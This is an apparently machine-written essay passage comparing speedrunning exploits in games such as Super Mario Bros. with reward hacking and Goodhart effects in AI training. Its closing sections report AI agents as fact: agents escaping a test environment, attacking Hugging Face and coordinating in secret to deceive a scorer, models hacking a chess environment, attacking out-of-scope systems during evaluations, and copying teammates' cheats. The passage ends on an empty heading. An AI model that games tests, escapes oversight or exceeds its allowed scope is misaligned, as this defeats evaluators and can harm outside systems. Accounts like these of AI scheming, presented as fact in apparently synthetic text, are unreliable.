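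These last records have come from cleaner play. As early as 2018, the former record holder Darbian told Motherboard in *The 33 Year Quest for the Perfect Run of Super Mario Bros* that the game had become a matter of how many tricks from tool-assisted runs a person could fit into one attempt. So the human record measures how close people have come to the best known run, which may not be the best possible one.

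The fastest run anyone has composed takes 4:54.265, but nobody has proved that this is the minimum, and such runs do improve. Players found the flagpole glitch while working on a tool-assisted run, and Motherboard called it the most significant discovery in several years. TechSpot's *We're just four frames away from the perfect Super Mario Bros. speedrun* (2026) says that someone could still find a new strategy, but that this is probably wishful thinking. That may well be true if we only care about time.

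### A new glitch after 40 years

In April 2026, players announced that they had achieved arbitrary code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* Drawing on Giovanni Colantonio's report in Polygon, Fujinuma and colleagues cite the discovery as an example of what speedrunners can still find 40 years after a game's release. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026), which relays the Polygon report, adds that setting up the glitch takes longer than beating the game normally, according to Kosmic, a leading runner who worked on it.

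It began in March 2025, when *The Lost Levels*, the Japanese sequel built on the original, crashed on a casual player in the final level. The player posted the clip, according to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game*. Experienced players worked out that they could use the crash to run code. This saved 17 seconds in a run of under eight minutes, almost 39 years after the game came out, according to *Mario's Next ACE*, an article on speedrun.com.

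One of those players, threecreepio, then checked the original game. He writes on TASVideos that he was "confident that it was of course not possible". He spent April to October 2025 trying every combination of enemies he could get the game to produce, and none worked. Then he realized that the game replaces the enemies called Goombas with Buzzy Beetles after a player has beaten it once, and that Buzzy Beetles can turn round and walk to where he needed one. A Buzzy Beetle in that position made the processor jump to the addresses of the graphics chip, which seemed useless.

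Another player, OnehundredthCoin, had already spent months writing tests of that chip for emulator developers. He showed that the height of a nearby squid could serve as a single instruction. He tried all 256 possible values and found about 20 that wrote to a potentially useful place. Playing as Luigi instead of Mario moved the target by one byte, and one of the resulting changes to the program led the processor to the controller inputs. The whole project took about a year.

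The discovery is good evidence that a long search can miss the deepest kind of exploit. Players had studied this game for decades, and one commenter on the run listed "SMB1 is too well studied to have ACE hiding in it" (ACE is arbitrary code execution) among falsehoods speedrunners believe. The discovery also fits the claim that stronger optimization finds deeper exploits, since more effort and better knowledge of the hardware produced a deeper one here. But this is one game, and we hear about it because the search succeeded.

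The new glitch also complicates the argument that optimizing a measure leads to deeper exploits, because it does not improve the record. Its makers say that their goal was to achieve the impossible, and someone interested only in finishing time would have had little reason to spend a year on it. In *The Lost Levels*, the same kind of exploit saved 17 seconds, so a search for speed would have favoured it there. Optimizing a score leads to deeper exploits only where they improve the score, or where the search passes through them on the way to something else.

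### Exploits depend on the interface

The 2026 glitch works only on the version of *Super Mario Bros.* for the Famicom Disk System, a Japanese add-on that loaded games from disks. The add-on copies the program into memory that isn't protected against overwriting, so a stray write can change the game's code. A cartridge keeps that code in read-only memory. Two nearly identical versions of the game therefore have different exploits because of where the hardware stores the program.

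For the cartridge version, players had already found a way to run code by changing cartridges while the console was on. TASVideos describes one such run that uses *Tennis*, which counts the player's footsteps in the same byte that *Super Mario Bros.* uses to decide which world to start in. The run also uses *Super Mario Bros. 3* to write code into memory. Nobody could find this exploit by searching *Super Mario Bros.* alone, because it depends on the other two games.

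Input speed also matters. A July 2026 run of the American *Super Mario Bros. 2*, published by TASVideos (2026), sends button presses very rapidly to exploit a bug in the code that reads the controller, then runs code that takes the player directly to the final room. A player limited to pressing buttons at a normal rate could not do this.

AI agents in game research usually have much narrower interfaces than human runners do. According to Cook and colleagues, agents in a well-known Mario competition for AI made 25 decisions a second, while the original game runs at about 60 frames a second. Such an agent can't perform a trick that depends on one exact frame. Researchers also tend to give agents a simplified list of legal moves. Human runners of *Resident Evil 7* open the graphics menu several times during a run to change the frame rate limit, but Cook and colleagues know of no game-playing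 agent that has had access to the settings. If an agent like this finds no deep exploits, its interface may have ruled them out.

Restricting the interface doesn't always stop an exploit, however. The adapter in the *Pokémon* project cancels any input that presses left and right together, or up and down together, so the team couldn't directly enter many of the numbers they needed. Instead, they read the buttons in two successive frames and subtracted one number from the other, which took an extra frame per byte.

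### Would a larger system have deeper exploits?

Speedruns may understate what powerful AI could do, partly because a game limits what an exploit can achieve. At worst, an exploit gives someone full control of a Super Nintendo, which can still be switched off, and most of these exploits can do little more harm than corrupting a save file. An AI system that acts through computers with access to money, machinery or other people's data could do far more with the same degree of control over its immediate surroundings.

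A larger system also has more code and more interactions between its parts, so it probably contains more flaws. It is less clear that the flaws are deeper or easier to find. The four Mario games that Forward and colleagues studied show how loose the connection is. They list the following human records, as they stood in early 2024, for finishing each game by any route:

| Game | Release | Record |
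|---|---|---|
| *Super Mario Bros.* | 1985 | 4:54 |
| *Super Mario Bros. 3* | 1988 | 3:00 |
| *Super Mario World* | 1990 | 0:41 |
| *Super Mario 64* | 1996 | 6:20 |

The first three games became more complex from one to the next, and the record got shorter each time. *Super Mario 64*, the fourth, was the first in 3D and was made by a larger team, but it has the longest record of the four. Four games are too few for a trend, and finishing time is a poor measure of depth, but nothing here suggests that larger games are reliably easier to break.

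Small size may even have helped the players. In the disk version of *Super Mario Bros.*, the glitch sends the processor to an address just 22 bytes before the controller inputs. A small error like this is more likely to land near something the player controls when the whole game fits into so little memory. A larger system also has more places to search, so it could contain more flaws in total while any particular one takes longer to find.

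Forward and colleagues note that programmers for old consoles had to use aggressive tricks to make games run at all, and that many of these tricks are known to cause bugs. The consoles also had few of the barriers between code and data that are standard in modern computers. A misplaced enemy can easily become an instruction partly because of this 1980s hardware. To predict how deep the exploits in a larger system go, we would need to know how well it separates code from data, what inputs it accepts and what it can reach, and we can't learn any of these from its size.

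## How much depends on games being fixed and repeatable?

An old console game is deterministic, so the same inputs from the same starting state always produce the same result. Players can also reset it as often as they like. Both properties make exploits much easier to find, and much of the world lacks one or both. If deep exploits depend on these properties, speedruns are weaker evidence about AI systems that act on people, markets or machinery than about AI systems that face a fixed test.

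### Rehearsal on a perfect copy

An emulator can save the complete state of a game, so the maker of a tool-assisted run can retry any moment under identical conditions. Once a trick works, it will also work in the finished run, as long as nothing earlier changes.

Players can control even luck, because a console calculates its "random" numbers by a fixed procedure. In a common version described by TASVideos, the program multiplies the previous number by a constant, adds a second constant, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. Speed Demos Archive's *Random Number Generators* notes that a player can force the same events by repeating exactly the same actions. To get a different result, the player changes something small. In *Super Mario 64*, the generator cycles through 65,114 values, and a puff of dust from Mario's feet advances it by four places. TASVideos explains that the makers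 of a 2026 run that collects all 120 stars used this to influence where coins appear and what enemies do.

Save states also make unlikely combinations easier to get. Suppose a player needs three lucky events in a row, each with a 1 in 16 chance. The chance of getting all three in one attempt is 1 in 4,096. If the player can save after each event, each takes about 16 tries, or about 48 in total.

A recent run of *Prince of Persia* on the Super Nintendo shows how far this kind of rehearsal can go. *Challenger's SNES Prince of Persia "warp glitch" in 07:15.383* (Challenger, 2026) describes a glitch that skips 15 of the game's 20 levels within the first minute. When a player chooses "Game End" from the pause menu, the program runs one more frame before it quits. If the player does this on the last frame before the prince enters a new room, the program loads and draws that room during the extra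 frame, while it is halfway through shutting the game down. It draws some loose rubble using out-of-date memory addresses, and the rubble appears as a cloud of garbage somewhere on the screen. If the prince is touching the cloud during that frame, the program overwrites a value in memory. The value might be the current level, which is what the player wants, or the prince's health or the address of his graphics.

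The run lasts 26,166 frames, and Challenger returned to a saved state 62,095 times while making it, more than twice per frame. Some of the work dealt with side effects that appear long after the glitch. For example, Challenger deliberately has the prince die while touching the exit of Level 17, because otherwise the game would get stuck at the start of Level 20. A player who couldn't go back would discover that problem only after it had ruined the run. By July 2021 Challenger had a version that was 258 frames longer and had taken 52,416 returns to a saved state. Over the next five years, Challenger made 9,679 more returns and saved about four seconds.

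A copy is useful for rehearsal only if it matches the original in the details the exploit uses. Challenger played the American version of *Prince of Persia* because the glitch doesn't work properly in the Japanese one. Other searches can use a much rougher copy. *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics*, an essay on Gwern's website, mentions a run of the bat-and-ball game *Breakout* whose maker built a simplified simulation and searched it for six CPU-years (the work one processor would do in six years). The simulation presumably had to reproduce the ball's movement accurately, but not the contents of the console's memory.

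### How much noise can an exploit survive?

Suppose a run needs 10,000 inputs, and each works with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that they all work is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. An exploit that needs only ten inputs would work about 90% of the time, even if each input worked with probability only 0.99. So a small chance of error per input can make a long sequence almost certain to fail, while a short one still usually works.

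Free restarts make a big difference to the long sequence. A player who started again after every mistake would need about 22 million inputs, on average, to get through all 10,000 without a mistake. At 60 inputs per second, that is about 100 hours of play, which a dedicated runner might well put in. The essay on Gwern's website mentions runners who play a game 10,000 times hoping for good luck and a flawless performance. With a save state after every input, the player would need only about 10,010 inputs. An agent that gets a single attempt and can't correct its mistakes has almost no chance of completing the sequence.

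Feedback can help even without a restart. The figure of 1 in 22,000 assumes that the player never checks the result of an input. Suppose the player checks after every 100 inputs and can repeat a block that went wrong. Each block works about 90% of the time. With the same accuracy per input, the whole sequence succeeds 40% of the time if the player can retry each block once, and 92% of the time with two retries.

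But feedback can't help once a mistake has ended the attempt. The long sequence contains ten mistakes on average. If one in ten is fatal, the chance of success can't exceed 37%, however many times the player can retry after the others.

Experiments with Atari games show the same difference between blind sequences and feedback. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) examines a widely used collection of Atari games for testing AI, all of them originally deterministic. It describes a crude algorithm called the Brute, which keeps a record of the action sequences it has tried and repeats the best one, with occasional random changes. In *Space Invaders*, the Brute scored 1,432 on average, against 673 for DQN, a neural network that chooses its actions by looking at the screen. (The Brute did badly in some other games, such as *Freeway*, where it scored 1.1 against DQN's 32.2.)

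The researchers then added "sticky actions", which gave the game a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They tested three algorithms this way, and only the Brute got substantially worse. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents software for such experiments, reports that sticky actions usually also lower the scores of agents that respond to the screen, but that these agents still learn. One would expect this, because the games were made for human players, who can't time their inputs perfectly either. *First return, then explore* (2020) argues on those grounds that an agent should be able to match human scores despite the noise.

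### A glitch that nobody could repeat

Real consoles are slightly less repeatable than emulators. According to TASVideos, when one tester played back the 120-star run of *Super Mario 64* five times with stereo sound, the times varied by 0.12 seconds over about 74 minutes, though the inputs worked each time. Runners have never managed to repeat another, much stranger event in the same game.

In 2013, the speedrunner DOTA_Teabag was playing the level Tick Tock Clock when Mario suddenly shot up to a higher platform. Runners wanted to use this "upwarp", and one of them, pannenkoek2012, offered $1,000 to anyone who could replicate it (SiliconANGLE, 2015). Nintendo Life's *A Rogue Space Particle Could Be Responsible* (2021) says nobody ever saw it again. There still seems to be no report of anyone reproducing it with controller inputs.

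Directly changing a single bit of the number that stores Mario's height produces the same effect. This led to a popular theory that radiation from space had flipped the bit. The player who recreated the upwarp called that "a bit far-fetched", according to IFLScience's *Radiation From Space May Have Helped A Super Mario Speedrunner Save Time*. Experienced players on the TASVideos forum also reject the theory. They suspect a hardware fault or a brief electrical disturbance, and say people have spent many hundreds of hours looking for a cause in the game's decompiled code. One forum member was unconvinced, noting that the only attempt they knew of to recreate the original run frame by frame covered 30 of 300 frames.

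The experienced players are probably right. Some caution is reasonable, because a player who had been confident that arbitrary code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* was impossible later helped achieve it. But if a hardware fault caused the upwarp, no search over controller inputs could turn it into an exploit, however useful it would be to runners. Runners sometimes make faults more likely, for example by putting consoles on hotplates, as IFLScience mentions, but a trick still has to work often enough to be worth attempting.

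Repeatability matters for the existence claim because a list of strange things a system has done once would overstate how many exploits the system contains. The overstatement would be small for a program in an emulator but could be large for a very noisy system.

### Do glitches depend on knowledge from outside the game?

The commenter on Bailey's note objected that glitches rely on knowledge from outside the game. If so, an AI acting in the world is like Mario rather than the player, and it could do something comparable only if the universe were a simulation and the AI somehow escaped from it. Another commenter replied that evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning are famous for finding glitches from inside a game, without any model of how it works.

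*Back to Basics* (2018) describes a neural network trained to play *Q\*bert*, in which a character hops around a pyramid of platforms. In each round, the training algorithm made 798 random variations of the network, had each one play the game, and used a weighted average of the 50 highest scorers to update the network. One of the resulting agents finished the first level and then began jumping around, seemingly at random. The platforms started to blink, the game did not advance to the second level, and the agent gained close to a million points. The researchers did not know why. Finding the bug did not require any understanding of the game's code.

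So the objection is wrong about glitches in general, but more plausible for the deepest ones. Players who achieved arbitrary code execution in the Mario games knew in detail what the processor and graphics chip would do, and an agent that learns only from its score would get no reward for completing half of such a setup. The reply also cited chess endgame databases, which list perfect moves for positions with few pieces. These are weaker support because they show that exhaustive search can find moves no person would think of, not that it can find glitches.

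Much depends on what corresponds to the game. If it is the physical universe, an AI has no source code to read and has to work out the rules from inside, as scientists do. But the argument about proxies mostly concerns things people have built, such as a set of automated tests or a reward model (a neural network trained to predict how people would rate an answer). An AI agent may be able to read the test program, or may know from its training data how such programs usually work. It would then have outside knowledge without having to escape a simulation.

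Knowing which kinds of exploits are common probably doesn't remove the need to search each system. *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics* observes that tricks from one game teach a runner little about any other. The next game will also have numbers that overflow (grow too large for the space that stores them), but in different places, and those overflows may be useless for speedrunning. Someone who knows that overflows are common still has to find a useful one, which is much easier in a system that can be reset.

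The *Q\*bert* exploit was also unreliable. When the researchers kept the network the same and varied only the starting conditions, 22 out of 30 games ended with a low score. But the average over all 30 was about 263,000 points, roughly sixteen times the average from the next best of their three training runs. An algorithm that selects for average score would keep an exploit like this even though it usually fails. Here, the only consequence of failure was a low score in that game. The same success rate would be much less attractive if a failed attempt led somebody to shut the agent down.

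### Chaos and precise plans

In a chaotic system, small errors grow so quickly that nobody can plan far ahead. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, works through the case of a ball bouncing between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between them is 5 cm. Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance d. It then hits the curved edge at a slightly different point, where the surface is tilted by an extra angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles that angle. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, the error is at least:

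2L/R × d = 5d

An initial error of d grows to at least 5^N × d after N bounces. An initial error the width of an atom, 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. Better measurement helps little, because an initial error a thousand times smaller would allow only about four more bounces. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball for more than 12 bounces.

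Console games are often just as sensitive, since a delay of one frame can change the random numbers that follow. But an emulator stores the state exactly, so the player starts with no error. In a discussion of a related LessWrong essay, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one participant suggested calling chaotic systems "steerable", because a person who knows the state and the dynamics can direct them with a very weak push. Another answered that if a system is unpredictable in practice, nobody knows its state and dynamics precisely. Unlike pinball players, the makers of tool-assisted runs do know them precisely, so they can steer a whole game by delaying a button press.

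Heninger's calculation seems right, but he also concluded that chaos limits how skilled a player can be. Several people disputed this when *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* appeared on LessWrong. Heninger himself notes that professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps where its path is predictable. A reviewer there quoted Gwern as saying that professionals can go for days without losing a ball, and that fatigue is the main limit. If so, the 12-bounce limit has little effect on how many points a player can score.

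In a long reply, one commenter argued that an agent can control a system without predicting it far ahead, as long as it can make corrections quickly. For example, fusion reactors contain extremely chaotic plasmas, and the systems that control them are very fast but not very smart. The commenter added that a person who only wanted a high pinball score would cheat by moving the ball with a magnet from outside, opening the back of the machine, or editing a photograph of the scoreboard. This second point matters most for an argument about proxies, because all of these methods raise the score without requiring the player to predict any bounces.

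*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos would also rule out successful human planning. People live among the same chaotic systems and still plan successfully by relying on the parts of the world that are predictable. To show that a far more capable AI could do little better, a critic would have to show that people have already found almost all of those parts.

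Lack of information and access can still limit what an AI does. A commenter who defended Heninger argued that an AI can't use details it hasn't measured, or act more precisely than its equipment allows. He compared this to Go, where even a perfect player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones. That is true, but the comparison doesn't show how large an advantage people have in any real situation. It is also often possible to predict something less than the exact outcome, and AI Impacts gives the statistics of chaotic motion as one possibility. An exploit that relies on an average can therefore work in a system where an exact sequence would fail.

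### Which AI settings resemble games?

AI systems work in settings that differ a great deal in how repeatable they are. The table gives a rough sorting.

| Setting | Same response to the same input? | Can the agent try again? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of a program | Nearly always | Yes |
| A scoring program or reward model that stays fixed | Yes, apart from any deliberate randomness | Yes, during training |
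| A simulator | Yes, if it reuses the same random numbers | Yes |
| A computer system in live use | Often, until its owners or users change something | Sometimes, but failures may raise an alarm |
| Physical machinery | Roughly | Only if failure does no damage |
| A person | No, because people remember | Rarely, though there are many other people |
| A market | No, because trades move prices | No |

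Reinforcement learning is near the top of the table because an AI system can attempt similar tasks many times and a failed attempt does no lasting harm. Speedruns are therefore most informative about exploits that AI systems find in training or in fixed tests they can take repeatedly.

An AI system may have only one chance to use an exploit after training, but it could have learned the exploit during training or could rehearse on a copy of its target. Exact copies of ordinary software are often available, so an agent could search as patiently as a speedrunner and then use the result once. Nobody has an exact copy of a person or a market. A simulation might reveal a broad weakness, but a plan that depended on fine details, as the *Prince of Persia* warp does, would probably fail on the real person or market.

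Having many targets can partly make up for the lack of a reset. Suppose a fraudulent message fools one person in a thousand. Sending it to a million people would fool about a thousand of them, even though the sender can't expect better luck by trying the same person twice. This works only if the exploit is short, each failure does the sender little harm, and the people who see through it don't warn the rest.

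The longest and most exact tool-assisted runs are a poor guide to what AI could do in the settings at the bottom of the table. A plan that needed thousands of precise steps involving people and markets, with no chance to correct mistakes, would almost certainly fail, however clever the planner was. A capable AI would have little reason to choose such a plan if it could use a short exploit or adjust its actions as it went along.

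Developers can make a training environment less repeatable by adding noise, such as sticky actions. This should discourage long memorized sequences, but it won't reliably remove exploits. The *Q\*bert* researchers began each training game with a random delay of up to 30 steps, and their algorithm still found the bug.

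## Does it matter that speedrunners look for exploits on purpose?

Speedrunners usually try to break the game. They study its code for weak points and may work on a promising glitch for months before it saves any time. As far as anyone can tell, the agent that found the bug in *Q\*bert* was not trying to do this. One can therefore object that speedruns only show what happens when skilled people attack a system. An AI system trained on a proxy need not be trying to attack anything. If its training went well, it may simply have learned to do the work and have little tendency to look for flaws in the scoring. On this view, speedruns are a poor guide to how it will behave.

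The objection is strong for the deepest exploits, such as arbitrary code execution in *Super Mario Bros.*, which players pursued for its own sake. It is less clear that intent matters for simpler exploits, because a proxy can fail without anyone trying to exploit it.

### Attacks and extremes

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who has a goal G but can only act on a proxy M. The regulator permits only states of the world in which M is at least some threshold c, and selects harder by raising c.

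An extremal Goodhart effect occurs when this selection pushes the world into states where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds, which can happen without anyone intending it. One of their examples is an instrument that reads too low once the wind is stronger than its design allows. Someone using it to estimate wind damage would get good estimates in ordinary weather and bad ones in a hurricane. The same thing can happen when people fit a simple formula to a complicated relationship, since the formula may be accurate over the range they observed while the terms they left out become important beyond it.

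In an adversarial Goodhart effect, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the failure. The traditional example, which may not be true, comes from colonial India, where British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant model this by adding the regulator's measure to whatever the agent already wanted:

new goal of the agent = old goal of the agent + M

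Reinforcement learning could have this effect on an AI system if the system comes to care about its reward, but training with a reward doesn't guarantee that it will.

Speedrunners are more like the cobra breeders than the wind gauge, since they have their own goal and look for states that the developers didn't foresee. However, the two effects overlap, because an agent can do its damage by creating extremal effects, as Manheim and Garrabrant note. The *Ocarina of Time* warp is an example, since a 23-minute run is far outside the range in which a faster time means better play. Runners reached that range on purpose, but finishing time would have been just as poor a measure of ordinary play if someone had reached it by accident. An argument about AI that relies on extremal effects therefore needs only a selection process strong enough to reach such states.

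### Selection without intent

Garrabrant argues in *Optimization Amplifies* that optimization of any kind, adversarial or not, makes small probabilities much larger. For example, a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of exceeding 4. Keeping the largest of 10,000 draws involves no adversary, yet it raises the chance to 27%, and keeping the largest of 100,000 raises it to 96%.

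The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that makes honest mistakes. Suppose one answer in 10,000 happens to contain something that makes an automated grader score it far too highly. A developer who generates one answer will almost never see this, but one who generates 10,000 and keeps the highest-scoring answer has a 63% chance of ending up with an answer like that. Reinforcement learning does something similar over many rounds, because it strengthens whatever behaviour happened to score well. This is presumably how OpenAI's boat-racing agent learned to drive in circles.

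Selection can also turn a tiny flaw in a measure into a large difference in the result. In a second example from the essay, we draw random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep either the one furthest from 0.499 or the one furthest from 0.501. With ten numbers, the two rules nearly always pick the same one, but with a million, the first almost certainly picks a number very close to 1 and the second a number very close to 0. Someone who compared the rules only on small samples would conclude that the difference between them didn't matter.

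But selection can only find exploits that exist. The essay opens with a puzzle about numbers whose digits are all 0 or 1 in several bases at once. The number 82,000 has this property in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a rough estimate suggests that no number above 1 also has it in base 6. One commenter pointed out that if no such number exists, building a superintelligence won't change that. Similarly, hard selection gives us reason to expect that a search will find the exploits within its reach, but not that a particular system contains any.

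Intent still makes a big difference to how many attempts it takes to find an exploit. Suppose a deliberate attacker succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and an undirected search in one out of 10,000. The attacker needs about 7 attempts for an even chance of success, and the undirected search needs about 7,000, which an AI developer can easily run. Suppose instead that the exploit requires four steps in a single attempt, each with those same odds, and that the score doesn't improve until all four are in place. The attacker then needs about 7,000 attempts, and the undirected search needs about 7,000 trillion.

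These numbers are made up, but they illustrate where the objection may apply. Speedruns may be a reasonable guide to what undirected selection will find when exploits are short, or when each step raises the score a little. They are a poor guide when an exploit needs a long chain of steps that look useless until the end. Finding those exploits probably requires something like a runner's understanding of the system and desire to break it.

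### An agent that cares about the goal

Even if a training process selects for exploits, the system it produces may not go on looking for them. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* that this depends on what the system cares about. In the earlier example of the teacher who marks homework, suppose one pupil wants the highest possible mark and another wants to learn history. If the first pupil discovers that the teacher overrates long essays, the discovery is useful, and the pupil has reason to look for more such weaknesses. The second pupil has no reason to look for them, since fooling the teacher would not teach her any history.

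Turner's example is an AI that people want to produce diamonds. Suppose they train it to care only about how many diamonds a very smart person thinks its plan would produce. The AI then has a reason to search for plans that the person will overrate, and this reason grows stronger the more completely it adopts the objective. Turner considers any approach that relies on a grader withstanding such a search "doomed". He also thinks such approaches are unnecessary, because he finds it easy to describe plausible ways of training an agent that cares about the goal itself.

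Turner therefore agrees with much of the argument from speedrunning for agents that pursue a grade, but he rejects the assumption that every capable agent must pursue one. He seems right about what an agent would deliberately look for. An agent that cares about diamonds has to judge its plans, and its judgment will have flaws, but it has no reason to seek out plans that exploit those flaws.

An agent that cares about the goal may still choose such plans by accident, because anyone who compares many options using imperfect estimates tends to pick one they have overrated. If all the options are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of three options is overrated by 0.85 on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 by 3.2. Caring about the goal helps because it gives the agent a reason, which a grade-seeker would lack, to double-check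 an estimate that looks too good.

The bigger uncertainty is whether developers can reliably produce an agent that cares about the goal. A plausible description of how training might do this doesn't show that it will. An agent whose values came out slightly wrong could also do a lot of harm without ever fooling a grader, though we would learn little about that problem from speedruns.

### Where each argument applies

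Garrabrant's argument fits best when a developer generates many answers and keeps the one a grader rates highest. The intentions of the system that wrote the answers hardly matter, because the developer selects among them afterwards.

The comparison with speedrunning also fits reinforcement learning against a flawed score, but only for behaviour the system tries during training. An exploit the system never tries earns no reward, so training can't strengthen it. A system that comes across many exploits might learn a general habit of looking for them, while one that rarely does might just learn to do the tasks.

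Turner's warning is most relevant to an agent that searches for the highest-scoring plan as it works. Such an agent also most resembles a speedrunner, because it has a reason to look for flaws and can plan several steps ahead.

Both arguments are weaker for a system that only learns to predict what people write or do. One participant in the forum discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be* argued that such systems have no planning module, so the inputs to worry about are those that members of the public might submit. The same participant could not think of a reinforcement learning design for a powerful AI that would avoid searching for inputs that fool its own evaluation. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning to train language models as well, so the reassurance about purely predictive systems covers fewer systems than it used to.

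The risk that a grader will be exploited also depends on how it is used. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by the research organization FAR AI, argues that a main AI system is more likely to exploit a "helper" system that oversees it if the helper directly supplies its training signal, or if the main system is aware of its own situation. Exploitation is less likely if the main system's training goal is largely independent of the helper's output, as when the helper only inspects the system's internal workings. The risk also depends on the main system's ability and computing resources. So a grader that is fairly safe as an occasional check could be unsafe as a training target.

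### What runners stumble on, and what they decline

Discovery in speedrunning is less deliberate than the objection suggests, since players often find glitches by accident, as with the crash in *The Lost Levels*. Intent comes in afterwards, when experienced players recognize how the accident might be useful.

Cook and colleagues treat finding a glitch and finding a use for it as separate problems. Reinforcement learning sometimes solves the second without anyone understanding why the glitch works, because training makes an accident that raises the reward more likely to happen again. If the accident has no immediate effect on the reward, training doesn't reinforce it, whereas a runner might write it down and come back to it years later. The accidents in speedrunning therefore support the reply from selection only when an exploit raises the reward immediately, not when somebody has to develop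 it first.

Skilled players also sometimes choose not to use exploits they know about. Besides glitchless runs, *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (Backus, 2025) lists runs that avoid one specific glitch. Some categories have a "No Out Of Bounds" rule, which forbids techniques that push the player outside the intended space. The same player might use a glitch in an any% run and avoid it in a glitchless run.

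Categories that ban glitches are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem, because other players check the footage and would reject a run that used a banned glitch. Players therefore have to avoid those glitches to score well. These categories show that the ability to exploit a game doesn't determine whether players will, but they are little evidence of what players would do if cheating were rewarded and nobody was checking.

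Players' views of exploits also depend on whether they harm other players. Backus interviewed six people, who generally objected to exploiting bugs in ways that hurt another player but often enjoyed harmless bugs. We can't infer how common this attitude is from so few people, some of whom were acquaintances of the researcher. It matches the usual distinction between a single-player speedrun and cheating in a tournament.

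To interpret the evidence on AI, we need to separate the ability to find an exploit from the readiness to use it. In the simplest case:

rate of cheating = chance of finding an exploit × chance of using one after finding it

Suppose a weak model finds an exploit in 20% of tasks and uses it 90% of the time, so it cheats in 18% of tasks. A stronger model that finds an exploit in 80% of tasks but uses it only 5% of the time cheats in 4%. The stronger model is much safer in ordinary use, but it finds exploits in four times as many tasks. If something raised that 5% to 50%, the model would cheat in 40% of tasks.

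### Do current models look for exploits?

At least some AI systems also look for exploits on purpose. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym in July 2026 escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. This resembles a community of glitch hunters much more than an accident. A single incident can't show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that we can't assume an AI system lacks the runners' motive.

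Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, describes an earlier experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, told each model to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for it to beat fairly. OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, in some cases by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces, and never won a normal game. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. These rates are high, but the models could win only by hacking, and the instruction to win didn't require them to play fairly.

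The rules were clearer in a larger set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tasks in which a model has to find a hidden sequence of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. Each task has rules and a defined scope, and AISI counted any action outside them as cheating. No prompt told the models to cheat. Another language model reviewed records of their actions, and AISI treats the results as a lower bound because this reviewer may have missed some cases.

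Every model sometimes tried to cheat. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking computers that were not the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task, and the model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against a less secure system.

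These records make it hard to tell how much of the cheating was deliberate. The models often didn't mention it in their step-by-step reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some of them may have misunderstood the rules. Other cases are clearer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but carried them out anyway, and that Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions to them.

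Readiness to cheat can also change quickly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on tasks with automated checks and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

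Seeing a cheat could influence an agent by showing it how to cheat, by suggesting that cheating is acceptable, or both. To test the second possibility, Vaid changed only the cheat's label. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, and most copied one labelled as rejected, so the agents were not responding only to approval. In another experiment, agents moved to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. They couldn't copy the old solution, but they might have learned a general method from it.

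These results make it hard to treat a model's cheating rate as fixed. An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat most of the time in a team where another member has already cheated.

Planting the exploit is a more direct way to separate ability from readiness. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) adds detectable hacks to an existing set of coding and command-line tasks, so that software can determine with certainty whether a model used one. Efroni then varies how much the prompt reveals about the hack and tests whether prompting can prevent models from using hacks, including ones the prompt doesn't anticipate. If a model has read a description of a hack and still doesn't use it, failure to find the hack is unlikely to be the reason.

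Without planted hacks, researchers can only count the cheating they detect. The US standards agency NIST searched existing records of AI tests for cheating and had people check each reported case, but it warns that its search tool may have missed others. It also cautions that the models and the number of attempts differ between tests. Comparisons between models are more reliable when every model faces the same tasks.

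### Do more capable models cheat more?

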